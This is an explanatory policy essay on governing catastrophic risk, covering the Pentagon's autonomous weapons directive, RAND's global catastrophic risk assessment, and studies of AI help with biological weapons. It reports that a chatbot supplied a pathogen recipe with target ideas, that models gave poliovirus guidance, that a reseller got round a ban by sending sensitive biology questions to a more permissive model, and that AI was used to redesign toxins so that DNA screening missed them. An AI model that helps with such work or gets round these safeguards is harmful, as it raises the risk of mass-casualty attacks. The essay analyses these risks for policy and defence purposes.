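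The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, training for operators and designs that limit the probability and consequences of unintended attacks. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt, including some that defend a ship or base against sudden missile attacks under human supervision. A system such as Patriot would therefore probably be exempt from senior review, even though Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

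The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's agreement to supply the department cited it. Congress requires notice of changes to the directive and annual reports on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons. But in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that put speed first. In it he told officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not quite do what its operators intend). A new board can waive internal requirements that delay deployment, including some testing requirements. Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half in 2025.

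The directive and the strategy do not formally contradict each other, because a commercial chatbot that summarises intelligence is not an autonomous weapon. But a person could still decide to attack based on an error in the chatbot's summary, which is why Danzig objected to relying on human operators.

### Why drug regulation is hard to copy

Drug regulators deal with a similar problem. A company must test a new medicine on people before selling it, and doctors and the company report harm that appears afterwards. These reports are necessary because trials miss rare effects. If none of 3,000 volunteers suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 cases among ten million patients. Heart inflammation from the smallpox vaccine became clear only after health workers and soldiers began getting vaccinated.

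Reese and colleagues recommend much the same sequence for AI. Monitoring may have to continue for a long time, because CSET's *AI Accidents* suggests that machine learning models from 2020 could still be in use decades later, as programs in the 1960s language COBOL are today. The military could also release a system in stages, starting with uses where an error does little damage.

A trial shows how a system will perform later only if the conditions are similar, and an intelligent adversary can change them. If a system misidentifies one target in 10,000 because of an unusual pattern of light, an enemy who discovers the pattern can create it on purpose. Danzig pointed out that companies can test self-driving cars on public roads, whereas armed forces cannot fully rehearse what an opponent will do in battle.

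A drug regulator can keep all competing companies out of its market until they finish their trials, but no regulator has that power over both the United States and China. Secrecy also makes the monitoring harder. Doctors anywhere can read a warning about a drug, but a military that reports a fault in a weapon may show its enemies how to exploit it. The military could fix the fault before reporting it, but allies or rivals with similar systems would remain at risk in the meantime.

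## The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and RAND's assessment of six threats

Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk of an accident with new military technology. In December 2022 Congress asked for an even harder estimate, of the chance that a disaster would set back civilisation or end the human species within 30 years. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act gave this task to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). DHS and FEMA turned to RAND, whose researchers studied six threats and decided not to centre their work on probabilities.

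### What Congress asked for

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), a report on the bill by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, explains why one law covers such different dangers. All of them are unlikely, hard to foresee and could do worldwide harm. Pandemics, asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions would need a coordinated global response, and people might abuse new technology such as AI. The committee also cited the National Intelligence Council's view that such events were difficult and expensive to prepare for, but that planning could still provide some resilience.

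The Act names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and severe climate change, but not AI. Instead, the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title refers to "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". This wording covers accidents as well as the abuse that concerned the committee.

The law sets five main tasks:

| Task | Deadline |
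|---|---|
| Assess the risks and report to Congress | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add a strategy for protecting civilians to each federal emergency plan | None |
| Test the strategy in a national exercise | One year after adding it |
| Recommend preparations and new powers to Congress | None |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise |

The report to Congress must list every potential threat, including very unlikely ones, whereas British officials in 2019 left out any with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000. It must also give experts' estimates of the total risk over 30 years, and separate estimates for the most worrying threats "where reasonably feasible and credible".

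The strategy for civilians uses the kind of worst-case planning that US officials did in the 1950s. The U.S. Code requires planners to assume that several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. This is another reason to cover so many dangers together, because people without food, water or electricity need much the same help after a volcanic eruption as they do in a pandemic.

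The final Act was weaker than the bill the committee had approved. The bill gave the duties to the president, supported by a committee with a White House representative as co-chair, and required a report on whether the government could keep working through a catastrophe. Both provisions had been removed by October 2022, when the text appeared in the Congressional Record (2022) as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Act also leaves the Director of National Intelligence off the list of officials whom DHS must involve. The only new power it gives the homeland security secretary is to coordinate the work.

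### RAND's method

The work went to a research centre that RAND runs for DHS. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Matheny, who was running RAND by then, advised the team. The researchers used only unclassified literature, so outsiders can check their reasoning, which was not possible with the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. But the study therefore leaves out any classified intelligence on foreign weapons programmes.

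For each threat, Willis and colleagues traced the pathways from a cause to its consequences, making it easier to see which parts of the estimate are weak. A supervolcano, for example, would blast sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it would form droplets that reflect sunlight. The Earth would cool for up to three years, harvests would fail and people would starve. Geologists have good evidence that such eruptions happen, but nobody has rigorously estimated how many people would starve.

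It also shows where a government could intervene. The researchers give the example of a solar storm that threatens the electricity grid. Possible interventions include protecting equipment from the storm, switching it off automatically when a warning comes, keeping spare transformers, and storing enough food for people to manage until the power returns.

They then considered four kinds of consequence:

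- deaths, on a scale from millions or fewer to billions;
- ecosystem instability, such as the loss of farmland or fisheries;
- societal instability, meaning damage to the economy and government;
- reduced human capability, which covers health and people's control over their own lives.

RAND judged each threat by its intensity, geographic extent and duration, as well as by deaths. It did not want to rely on deaths alone because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still bring down governments. This is a fair criticism of a simple death count, but RAND offers no way to weigh one consequence against another. Health economists can compare death with disability using disability-adjusted life years, but officials have no similar measure for deciding whether ten million deaths are worse than a century of bad government.

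Finally, the researchers rated the evidence behind each assessment. They distinguished low confidence from low probability. Low confidence in a probability estimate means that new evidence could easily raise or lower it.

### Why RAND did not centre the work on probabilities

Willis and colleagues argued that there was too little evidence to estimate many of these probabilities. AI is new, supervolcanoes have erupted only rarely and long ago, and scientists do not fully understand how the climate might change abruptly. DHS had once asked specialists how likely terrorists were to choose each biological agent. Willis and colleagues expected asking specialists to work badly for new or poorly understood dangers, and said they would have low confidence in probabilities from any source for the foreseeable future.

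The RAND researchers also doubted that probabilities would make the six threats comparable. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, while the chance of a nuclear war depends on a few leaders and can change within days. Using probability as the main comparison would "submerge more information than it would reveal". They argued that a description of how a disaster might unfold is closer to how people think about danger, and that officials can use it to test whether their plans would work.

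They still gave likelihoods where they thought the evidence was good enough, or reported the range in other people's estimates:

| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres across | Once in about 100 years | Geological record, observations of asteroids |
| Asteroid about 300 metres across | Once in about 100,000 years | The same |
| Asteroid about 3 kilometres across | Once in about 10 million years | The same |
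| Supervolcanic eruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, less clear what they do worldwide |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1 percent | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Negligible to more than 80 percent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemic | Increasing | Strong for natural pandemics, little for accidental or deliberate ones |
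| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

### Eruptions and asteroids

A return period is the average gap between events. If supervolcanoes erupt once in 15,000 years, the chance is about 0.7 percent in any century, however long ago the last eruption was. (It was about 26,500 years ago, at Taupō in New Zealand.)

Even this figure is uncertain. Willis and colleagues collected estimates that range from 714,000 years down to 14,300, a fiftyfold difference. The estimates fell as geologists allowed for eroded or undiscovered deposits and other researchers began to count sulphur layers in polar ice. RAND adopted a figure near the low end because the latest studies of rock and ice roughly agreed.

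That number can be used to compare the expected deaths from an eruption and an asteroid impact, which the study does not emphasise. Willis and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the cooling after an eruption could kill from hundreds of millions to billions of people. A toll of 300 million would mean 20,000 expected deaths a year, and a toll of 3 billion would mean 200,000. If a 3-kilometre asteroid killed all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be only 800 a year. The eruption is therefore the larger danger even if the estimate of its toll is much too high.

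The present danger from large asteroids is even lower than their return period suggests, because astronomers have ruled out a collision with the known ones for at least a century. Volcanologists cannot similarly rule out a supervolcano eruption, although they might have weeks or years of warning.

How a government should spend money on a threat depends on whether the threat can be prevented, as well as on the expected deaths. NASA has tested a way to deflect an asteroid, but RAND found no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption. A government worried about supervolcanoes would therefore have to spend its money on monitoring, evacuation plans and food.

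### Natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics

Willis and colleagues expected natural pandemics to remain the greatest pandemic threat for the next decade. People are moving into wild habitats and travelling more, so a pandemic like COVID-19 might come every 25 to 50 years instead of once a century.

For influenza, RAND quoted probabilities for pandemics of different severity, which Britain's single worst-case scenario lacks. In any year, there is about a 3 percent chance of a pandemic like the mild one of 2009, a 1 percent chance of one that kills nearly 6 million people or more, and less than a 0.02 percent chance of one as deadly as that of 1918. The 1 percent figure alone implies almost 60,000 expected deaths a year. A health agency could use these numbers to decide how much to spend on vaccines.

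The evidence on laboratory accidents is poorer. Willis and colleagues cited a review of 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which people were exposed, accidentally or deliberately, to dangerous pathogens. They noted that laboratories able to handle such pathogens had multiplied since the late 1990s, especially after the anthrax letters of 2001. They still judged accidental pandemics less likely than natural ones, partly because they assumed that laboratories would take proper precautions, much as British planners had assumed that contact tracing would work. An assessment of accidents should also consider what happens when the precautions fail.

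To start a pandemic, an attacker must acquire a pathogen, process it, turn it into a weapon, plan its use and release it. Failure at any stage would probably prevent an effective attack. According to the study, a competent attacker could make people near the release seriously ill but could not be sure of starting a pandemic. Scientists cannot yet reliably predict from a virus's genes how well it will spread, and the virus may change once it infects people. Willis and colleagues expected researchers to solve many of these problems within about 30 years. They thought the risk of a deliberate pandemic might roughly equal that of a natural one by 2100.

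RAND's team reported much more alarming estimates without adopting them. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. The team responded with a rough calculation that a disease infecting a quarter of the world's population and killing a tenth of those infected would kill 200 million people, which would be terrible but would not threaten human survival. The arithmetic is right, but it has little bearing on Ord's estimate, because he was worried about pathogens designed to be worse than that.

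### AI as a threat multiplier

Willis and colleagues were mainly concerned that AI could make the other dangers worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people with little control over their own future. They thought the likelihood depended heavily on human decisions about AI's safety and use, and they were too uncertain to say with confidence how fast the risk was changing.

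RAND listed ways to prevent harm from AI, such as pausing development until safety procedures exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and being able to modify or withdraw a system that causes trouble. It listed none for response and recovery, because it did not know what an AI catastrophe would look like. This omission matters because the Act is largely about response and recovery. It also seems too pessimistic, since a relief plan that works when the electricity grid has failed would help whether the cause was a solar storm or an AI system.

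### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Suppose a disease will kill 500,000 people over the next ten years, and a supervolcanic eruption, if it happens, will kill 100 million. The government can afford only one of two programmes. A health programme would prevent 100,000 deaths from the disease, and a food reserve would prevent 20 million deaths in an eruption.

| Purchase | Deaths without an eruption | Deaths with an eruption |
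|---|---|---|
| Health programme | 400,000 | 100.4 million |
| Food reserve | 500,000 | 80.5 million |

If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 1,000 over the decade, the reserve saves an expected 20,000 lives and the health programme saves 100,000, so an official who maximises expected value chooses the health programme. The reserve is the better choice only if the chance is above 1 in 200.

An official who wants to avoid the worst outcome compares only the last column and chooses the reserve, because 80.5 million deaths are fewer than 100.4 million. This rule, which decision theorists call maximin, requires no probabilities, so it is attractive when experts disagree about them. If the danger were an AI catastrophe with a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, the second programme would save an expected 2,000 to 400,000 lives, and expected value would give no clear answer.

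The drawback of maximin is that it depends only on the worst case. It would still rank the reserve above the health programme if the reserve saved only 100,001 people in an eruption, one more than the health programme saves for certain, and few people would accept that ranking.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who also worked at DHS and advised the RAND team, has defended a limited version of the rule. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he rejected the broad principle that governments should stop anything that might be harmful, because stopping it can be harmful too. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argued that avoiding the worst outcome can make sense when that outcome would be catastrophic, officials cannot assign probabilities, and the precaution does not require giving up too much.

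In the example, choosing the reserve means giving up the 100,000 lives that the health programme would have saved, which is a large loss. A cheaper reserve that meant giving up only 1,000 lives would fit Sunstein's conditions much better. It would also have the higher expected value at any probability of catastrophe above 1 in 20,000.

But officials need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is to decide whether a precaution costs too much. Paying $1 billion to avoid a catastrophe is cheap if the chance is 1 in 100 and perhaps expensive if it is 1 in 100 million. The rule also gives little guidance when both choices could end in disaster, as Rendall found with nuclear disarmament. A pause in AI development could pose the same problem if it let a hostile government take the lead.

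RAND prefers plans that work reasonably well in many different futures. Suppose stronger hospitals and local food stores would save 90,000 people from the disease and 15 million in an eruption. That option is close to the best at every probability mentioned above. At 1 in 10,000 it saves an expected 91,500 lives, compared with 100,000 for the health programme, and at 1 in 50 it saves 390,000, compared with 400,000 for the reserve. A government that can find such an option hardly needs to settle the argument about probabilities. Often there won't be one, because some measures, such as deflecting an asteroid, help against only one threat.

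### The experts who do give numbers

RAND recommended more research, more international cooperation, and plans for threats with enough evidence behind them. This advice is sensible but does not help Congress decide how to divide $1 billion between AI safety and vaccines. Without numerical estimates, the money may go to whichever threat is described most vividly.

Some experts are willing to supply the numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed during the Cold War. Over three rounds, participants anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk from AI and gave their reasons, read what others had written, and could then change their answers. This reduces the influence of famous or forceful people and clears up some misunderstandings.

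The experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons, and 16.6 percent for reckless competition between developers or states.

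With practical safety measures in place, all 24 risks still had a chance above 5 percent, and five had a chance above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

These figures are hard to use for Congress's purpose. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, but the Act is about events that set back civilisation worldwide. The definition also combines very different harms. If the 21.5 percent refers entirely to disasters that kill a million people, expected deaths over five years are 215,000, but if it refers entirely to financial losses, they might be zero.

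The 18 risks also cannot be added together, because they overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a weapon, for example, could count under several headings. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, there would be an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Experts who have read one another's reasons may also agree more without being more accurate.

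This supports RAND's view that confidence in such numbers would be low, but it does not show that officials are better off without them. The specialists' answers are useful for comparing AI risks. Because they look only five years ahead, people can start checking them in 2030, which is impossible with an estimate of extinction by 2100. A wide range is also not always a reason to give no figure. RAND accepted a return period for eruptions after published estimates had varied fiftyfold, though geologists, unlike the AI specialists, could use evidence from rocks and ice to narrow the range.

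RAND could have made its study more useful by giving break-even probabilities, as Bozzette and colleagues did for smallpox vaccination. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 100 million people by a tenth. If the government values a life at $9 million, the programme is worthwhile if that chance is above about 1 in 90,000. If the money could instead go to the most effective charities, which save lives at $3,500 each, the chance has to be above about 3 percent.

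An official who thinks the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 can therefore tell, without an exact figure, that the programme meets the government's usual standard but not the charities'. The method still depends on the guess that the programme cuts the risk by a tenth, and for AI that guess may be as uncertain as the probability itself.

### Which duties the government has carried out

RAND's study completed the assessment. Willis and colleagues published it in 2024, after the 23 December 2023 deadline for the report to Congress, although DHS could have reported separately. The study would not have met the Act's requirements on its own. The Act requires an estimate of the total risk over 30 years, with no exception for poor evidence, but RAND's list of its tasks does not include such an estimate. RAND also studied six threats, although Congress had asked for a comprehensive list.

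Willis and colleagues described their assessment as a foundation for the strategy and the exercise that the Act also requires, both of which were still to come. These duties are easy to put off because the Act sets no deadline for the strategy, and the later deadlines depend on it. The publication of RAND's study is therefore not evidence that DHS and FEMA had gone any further by December 2026.

The reporting duty was still in force in the version of the law that PolicyRisk's *Report Required* reproduced on 22 September 2026. Unless Congress changes the law, the next assessment is due by December 2033.

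## AI assistance with biological weapons

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into the government office building next to the White House. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause the next pandemic if assembled correctly, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports. Casagrande was there to brief officials on AI, and he told them that a chatbot had given him the recipe. The chatbot had also offered ideas about weather conditions and targets, according to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026). Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* credits the demonstration with alerting White House officials to the danger.

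### What the test tubes proved

In *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, Hiebert (2025) identified the chatbot as Anthropic's Claude. He thought the briefing confirmed that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction.

It did not confirm that. Casagrande's consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had written the 2016 assessment of gain-of-function research, so he could tell a good answer from a bad one. He had not turned the ingredients into a live virus, which is the hard part, or shown how far he would have got with a search engine. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, OpenAI tested GPT-4 around the same time and saw the main risk as faster access to public but hard-to-find information. CSET later concluded that both novices and experts could cause biological harm without AI.

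The briefing did show that a commercial chatbot had answered questions it should have refused and that the ingredients were easy to get. Officials could act on both facts without accepting Hiebert's conclusion.

They could not use it to measure uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using an AI system. That requires comparing people who have the AI with similar people who do not, preferably while both groups do practical work.

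### Studies of plans and answers

In January 2024, RAND published an early comparison of biological attack plans made with and without chatbots. Teams playing terrorists had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan an attack. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The chatbots dated from 2023 and nobody tried to carry out a plan, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

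Other RAND researchers soon reached a more worrying conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reported that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus. They also disputed the common reassurance that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words. Their counterexample was a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage with written instructions, but he didn't use a chatbot, so it doesn't show how much AI adds. Brent and McKelvey also judged the models' answers themselves, much as Casagrande had, and had no comparison group.

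In March 2025 the National Academies reported on biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. Its committee thought these tools could help to design toxins but could not yet design an entirely new virus, and that anyone with a design would still have to make it in a laboratory. In August 2026, however, Stanford scientists reported that they had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses. These infect bacteria, not people, and the scientists needed a specialised laboratory to produce them.

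The gap between designing a weapon and making one had already come up in chemistry. In 2022 researchers told a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules, and it proposed thousands within hours. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin objected that drug companies use the same method and find very few candidates worth producing. Peter Bergen recounts the exchange in a history of terrorist weapons for CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy.

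### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

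Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
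| Experts' forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded in growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Several of the study's findings support scepticism about how much AI helps. AI did not raise the completion rate, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group's belief that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth.

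People who are more worried can point to the participants' partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group also grew cells about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial was too small to settle whether AI helped them complete the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing those tasks, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. The results do make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely. Hong and colleagues warned against treating them as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them. No comparable trial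 with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026.

More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group grew cells successfully, though experts had expected them to need a mentor, and five completed the whole core sequence without AI. This weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, although the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

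A modest uplift can also matter more than it seems. Suppose 100 people a year try to start a pandemic and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, for a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. If AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the risk rises to about 1 in 700. If it also leads ten times as many people to try, an effect that a laboratory trial cannot measure, the risk rises to about 1 in 70.

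*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 security specialists, 70 percent of whom thought AI already made the development of a bioweapon meaningfully more likely, or would within two to three years. Their main worry was that AI would help less skilled attackers. The trial is the closest test so far of that belief, and it supports it only weakly. Its forecasters, who also had relevant expertise, overestimated how well novices would do both with and without AI.

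### Aum Shinrikyo

Sceptics most often cite the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists. Its members experimented with botulinum toxin, and in the summer of 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of an eight-storey building in Tokyo. Nobody died, and scientists later found that the cult had used a strain meant for vaccinating animals, which is nearly harmless to people. The cult was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

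Bergen took the sarin attack as evidence that even terrorists with money and scientific training could not make a true weapon of mass destruction. He found the same pattern elsewhere. At its height Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but it produced only weak mustard gas. The anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI blamed on Bruce Ivins, a leading government biodefence researcher, killed five people. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 in an Orlando nightclub. Most people who want to kill have easier ways to do it. According to the Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats*, only 36 of the 209,706 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database over 50 years involved a biological weapon, or about 1 in 5,800.

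This record comes from a time when expertise was scarce. A knowledgeable adviser might have caught Aum's mistake in choosing its strain, and a chatbot could give such advice. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* adds that the cost and skill needed for biological weapons had been falling for nearly a century before AI could help.

Still, Aum had its own scientists, and people who think they know what they are doing may not ask for advice. Nor would advice have given Aum working equipment or kept the police away for longer. AI probably improves the chances of a group like Aum more than a lone beginner's, because the group already has money, premises and some of the skill. Hong and colleagues studied beginners, so their trial cannot show how large that difference is.

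Bergen himself sided with those who were concerned. He cited interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, which had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, although not for biological weapons. He also thought the warnings were more credible than those before the Iraq war because they came from the leaders of AI companies rather than politicians. That reason is weak, because the executives know their products but have no special knowledge of terrorists or laboratory work, and warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it.

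### The 2025 Munich exercise

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference held an exercise on the kind of attack that Aum failed to carry out. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O’Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which 14 senior figures from government, industry and research took part. In the scenario, an apocalyptic group called KILL-9 posed as a biotechnology start-up, bought what it needed and used biological design tools to alter a common childhood virus. The virus had infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million by the time a vaccine was ready, about a year after investigators identified the group.

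The participants judged this plausible and wanted governments to act soon. Several added that counterterrorism professionals take such events seriously despite their assumed low probability. They did not estimate that probability, and neither did the players of Dark Winter for smallpox in 2001. The scenario's expected toll is 600 deaths a year if its annual probability is 1 in 100,000, and 60,000 if it is 1 in 1,000.

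They also disagreed about what AI changes. Some argued that it could soon enable people to make biological weapons with much less skill than the members of KILL-9, who included trained virologists. Others answered that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. One participant thought that governments wanting such weapons already had the experts and so needed AI less.

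### Thresholds at the AI companies

AI companies have to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone can settle these arguments. They do this by setting capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company called this a precaution, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make such weapons.

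Others sometimes dropped that caution when they repeated the claim. In their foreword to the Munich report, Ernest Moniz and Wolfgang Ischinger wrote that Anthropic had found its latest model could help a person with a basic technical background develop such a weapon. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule this out, which is a much weaker claim.

Anthropic treats help with entirely new weapons as a separate danger with its own threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document on the models' risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true if the threshold requires more than significant help, but a reader who hears only that the model did not cross it will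 be too reassured.

The company restricted a wide range of biological questions on Fable 5 anyway. As with Cheney's one percent rule, it acted without waiting for proof. A mistaken restriction would do less harm than a mistaken mass vaccination, because a company can reverse a filter. Researchers complained that the restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful model blocked legitimate work, and the company loosened them in August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

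OpenAI applies its "high" threshold to models that could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. By the summer of 2025 it thought its models were close to that threshold in biology, and it invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss defences.

### Five cases of possible misuse

Tests show what a model can do, but not whether anyone dangerous is using it. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first such evidence from a developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people whose countries it does not serve had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons:

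- a grant application to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, more transmissible and better at evading immunity;
- a plan to study how bird flu adapts to mammals;
- a grant application on how viruses in the smallpox family disable the immune system;
- a collection of animal venoms, with software to improve on them;
- the redesign of several toxins for a national research programme.

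These people were working scientists, and none seems to have been a novice. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. The venom researcher was looking for painkillers, and the smallpox-family project was a proposal to weaken a virus. The context worried the company. For example, the chikungunya work was to take place at a military institute, and the toxin researcher had told Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports.

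Andrew Weber, who was responsible for biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the cases Anthropic found were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jacob Klein, who leads the Anthropic team that found them, told Volz that he did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research. The company presented the cases as evidence of scientists linked to hostile states getting round its controls, and "not of the imminence" of biological threats.

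Klein's reading fits the evidence better. When Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity linked to such states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also estimated that the uplift in the bird flu case was modest, because filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models, which mostly did clerical work and helped with planning. But in the smallpox-family case, its much stronger Opus 5 model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters let this through because the proposal was about weakening a virus.

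In the chikungunya case, the request came through a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of researchers. After Anthropic banned the platform, its operator was back within days, and then set up the software to send sensitive biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model. The National Research Council had complained that the 2006 bioterrorism assessment left out this kind of switching. The ban may have reduced the risk from Claude without much reducing the total risk.

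### Smaller attacks

Hersman and Nelson, whose commentary RAND also published, think that AI companies and governments have become preoccupied with a lone terrorist who starts a pandemic. They want more attention to terrorist groups, to hostile states, and to more likely attacks with chemicals, explosives or pathogens that do not spread between people. A model that refuses to discuss viruses may still help someone make a nerve agent, because the technical steps are different. Each danger therefore needs its own tests. Companies lack the classified intelligence to know which attacks are most likely, while governments cannot see how the companies' suspicious customers behave.

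Ranking threats by expected deaths does not obviously favour smaller, more likely attacks. An attack that would kill 100 people and has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year causes 10 expected deaths a year. A pandemic that would kill 60 million people causes the same number if its annual chance is 1 in 6 million. By this measure, anyone who thinks an AI-assisted pandemic is more likely than that would rank it above the smaller attack.

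Their case is stronger on warning and cost. They argue that somebody who asks an AI system about chemicals or explosives today may be rehearsing for a biological attack, and that a company that tests only for pandemic risks will miss that warning. Adding a few more tests costs little compared with most biodefence. Investigators can also check more easily whether such precautions work, because smaller attacks happen often enough to learn from.

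### Screening, testing and triggers

A virus designed on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, and most people would have to order the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Many do so voluntarily. The Biden administration issued a policy on screening in 2024, and President Trump ordered that a revised version be ready by August 2025. It had not appeared a year later. A White House official called the earlier policy inadequate and said the administration was strengthening it, according to a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

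Screening has gaps that an intelligent adversary would look for. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the American rules do not bind the whole private market, so an attacker can look for a supplier that does not check. Some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers described how they had used AI to redesign thousands of toxins so that screening software missed them. They did this only on computers, and then helped to patch the software. KILL-9's disguise as a start-up might also have passed a careless customer check. Even so, screening is harder to get round than a filter on a single model, because it applies to everyone who orders DNA, whichever chatbot they use.

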